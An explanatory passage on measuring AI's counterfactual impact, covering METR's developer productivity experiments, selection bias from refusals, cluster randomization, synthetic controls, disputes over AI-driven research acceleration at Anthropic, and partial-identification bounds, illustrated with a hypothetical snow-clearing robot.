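METR began a second study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

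AI seems to have started saving time, but METR (2026) considers the new figures very weak evidence of how much. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

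Holding back tasks can make an experiment underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and seven hours on each of the other four, cutting the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the experiment finds a saving of 10%. Even with a fair coin toss, the experiment can't measure the savings on tasks that were never submitted.

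METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true saving for these reasons. An outside reader's analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming large benefits for the missing tasks and developers. Those assumptions were deliberately generous, and the result was not meant as a best guess. Time had also become hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

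METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to comply. Another option is to give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their own but would be less realistic. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then couldn't hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the experiment would be worse at detecting small effects.

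Refusals would also distort q, because the people for whom the robot matters most are the most likely to refuse. Suppose six of ten households would clear a path with probability 0.9 if the robot stayed idle, and the other four, who depend on it, would do so with probability 0.2. The average is 0.62. If only the first six agree to give up their robots for the experiment, the estimate is 0.9, and the average impact on a path looks like 0.1 instead of 0.38.

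### Switching it off for a week or a whole village

Randomly withholding the robot from one household at a time doesn't deal with spillovers, since that household can borrow the one next door. The designers can instead switch off every robot on the street for randomly chosen weeks, so that nobody has a working robot to borrow.

One week can still affect the next. On the first morning of an idle week, the paths are clear from the day before, and people may wait for the robots out of habit. The designers can discard data from the first few days of each week. If q is 0.3 on the first day and 0.8 on the seventh, an experiment that switches every day will give an estimate near 0.3, and one that uses only data from the end of each week will give an estimate near 0.8. Both estimates can be right, because they describe pauses of different lengths. Longer periods give people more time to adapt, but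 a 16-week winter has only eight two-week periods.

Pausing the AI in this way doesn't recreate a world in which nobody built it, because people keep what they learned from it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during unexpected outages, workers who had been using the assistant still did better than people who had never had it.

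Suppose such a worker solves 100 problems a month before the AI arrives, 115 with it and 108 during an outage. The AI adds 15 problems compared with a world without it, but only 7 compared with the outage, so the outage understates its effect. If workers lose skills while using the AI, an outage can overstate its effect instead. Without data from before the AI arrived, a designer can't tell from a pause which error is larger.

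Withholding the AI from whole communities before anyone there has used it comes closer to showing what would happen if it had never been built. The designers choose twenty villages, give robots to ten of them at random, and compare the two groups after a few winters. People in the villages without robots go on buying shovels and arranging rotas. Most spillovers happen inside a village, so the comparison correctly counts them among the robots' effects. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recommends the same approach for social networks, using groups of people with few links to anyone outside.

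The price is a loss of precision, because people in one village resemble each other. With 50 households in each of the ten villages and a correlation of 0.1 between households in the same village, the 500 households provide about as much information as

500 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 85

independent ones. It is also much easier to keep a snow robot out of a village than a chatbot, as the block on ChatGPT in Italy suggests.

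### Synthetic controls and old trends

Once an AI is on sale everywhere, designers can no longer randomize who gets it. They can still compare a place that adopted it with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of places that didn't. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and researchers choose them so that the average matches the adopting place in the years before the AI.

Suppose that before robots came, people cleared 70% of their paths by eight in Ashby, 80% in Barton and 50% in Colby. A weighted average of two-thirds Barton and one-third Colby matches Ashby's 70%. (In practice, researchers match many years of data so that the fit is less likely to be luck.) Robots then arrive in Ashby only, and its figure rises to 95%. Barton and Colby have a snowier winter and fall to 74% and 47%. The same weighted average, called the synthetic Ashby, is now 0.74 × 2/3 + 0.47 × 1/3 = 65%,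 so the estimated impact of the robots is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30.

This describes Ashby as it would be if neither it nor its neighbours had ever got robots. But if Ashby's robots led the regional shovel factory to close, and the closure accounts for five points of the fall elsewhere, the true impact is only 0.25. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) deals with cases like this, where the treatment also affects the untreated. A forecast from Ashby's own past avoids using data from towns the closure affected, but it would miss the snowier winter unless the forecaster allowed for the weather.

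Researchers can also run out of unaffected cases to compare against. In Chen and Stratton's sample, 95% of companies had already introduced AI agents for programming. Any synthetic control would have to come from the remaining 5%, and companies that had not done so by 2026 are probably unusual in other ways.

An assessment of the AI company Anthropic shows how much an estimate of a world without the AI can depend on an earlier trend. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI had sped up the company's research. Scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It called that share very uncertain and warned that growth in the earlier period may have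 been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. If AI makes researchers faster, he argues, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the acceleration comes from that. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

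labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company responds by doubling its computing power, the rate of progress doubles. With the old computing power, the extra labour alone would have multiplied the rate by only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46, which is about 46% of the increase that occurred with both.

If a company bought computers because of the AI, it wouldn't have bought them in a world without it. Under a responsive baseline, the company chooses its computing power again, so the whole increase counts as the AI's impact. A low figure is right for the part that doesn't depend on the company's purchases. The dispute is partly about data and partly about whether the baseline should include the company's response.

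### What the data still leave open

When no comparison is good enough, designers can work out which values the data rule out. Suppose the robot was idle on 10% of snowy mornings, and the neighbour cleared the path on 78% of those. Nobody knows what he would have done on the other 90% if the robot had stayed idle. His average q over all snowy mornings is therefore between 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.078, if he would never have cleared the path on the others, and 0.078 + 0.9 = 0.978, if he always would have.

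An interval this wide is almost useless by itself, but one plausible assumption can narrow it a lot. If the robot broke down mainly in bitter cold, the neighbour would probably have been at least as willing to come out on milder mornings, which would put his average q between 0.78 and 0.978. This assumption may be wrong, for example if he comes out only when the cold makes him worry about an elderly neighbour.

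The same method works for people who refuse to take part. In the street where six of ten households joined and had an average q of 0.9, the average for all ten is between 0.54 and 0.94. This interval includes the true value of 0.62, which the experiment alone missed. A penalty that allows for a range of human models can use such an interval directly.

These bounds apply only to the kind of idleness that produced the data. More mornings with the robot switched off would narrow the range of q for a short pause. But q could still be anywhere between 0 and 1 for a street where nobody ever built a robot, unless the designers also assume something about how the neighbour would have lived without one.
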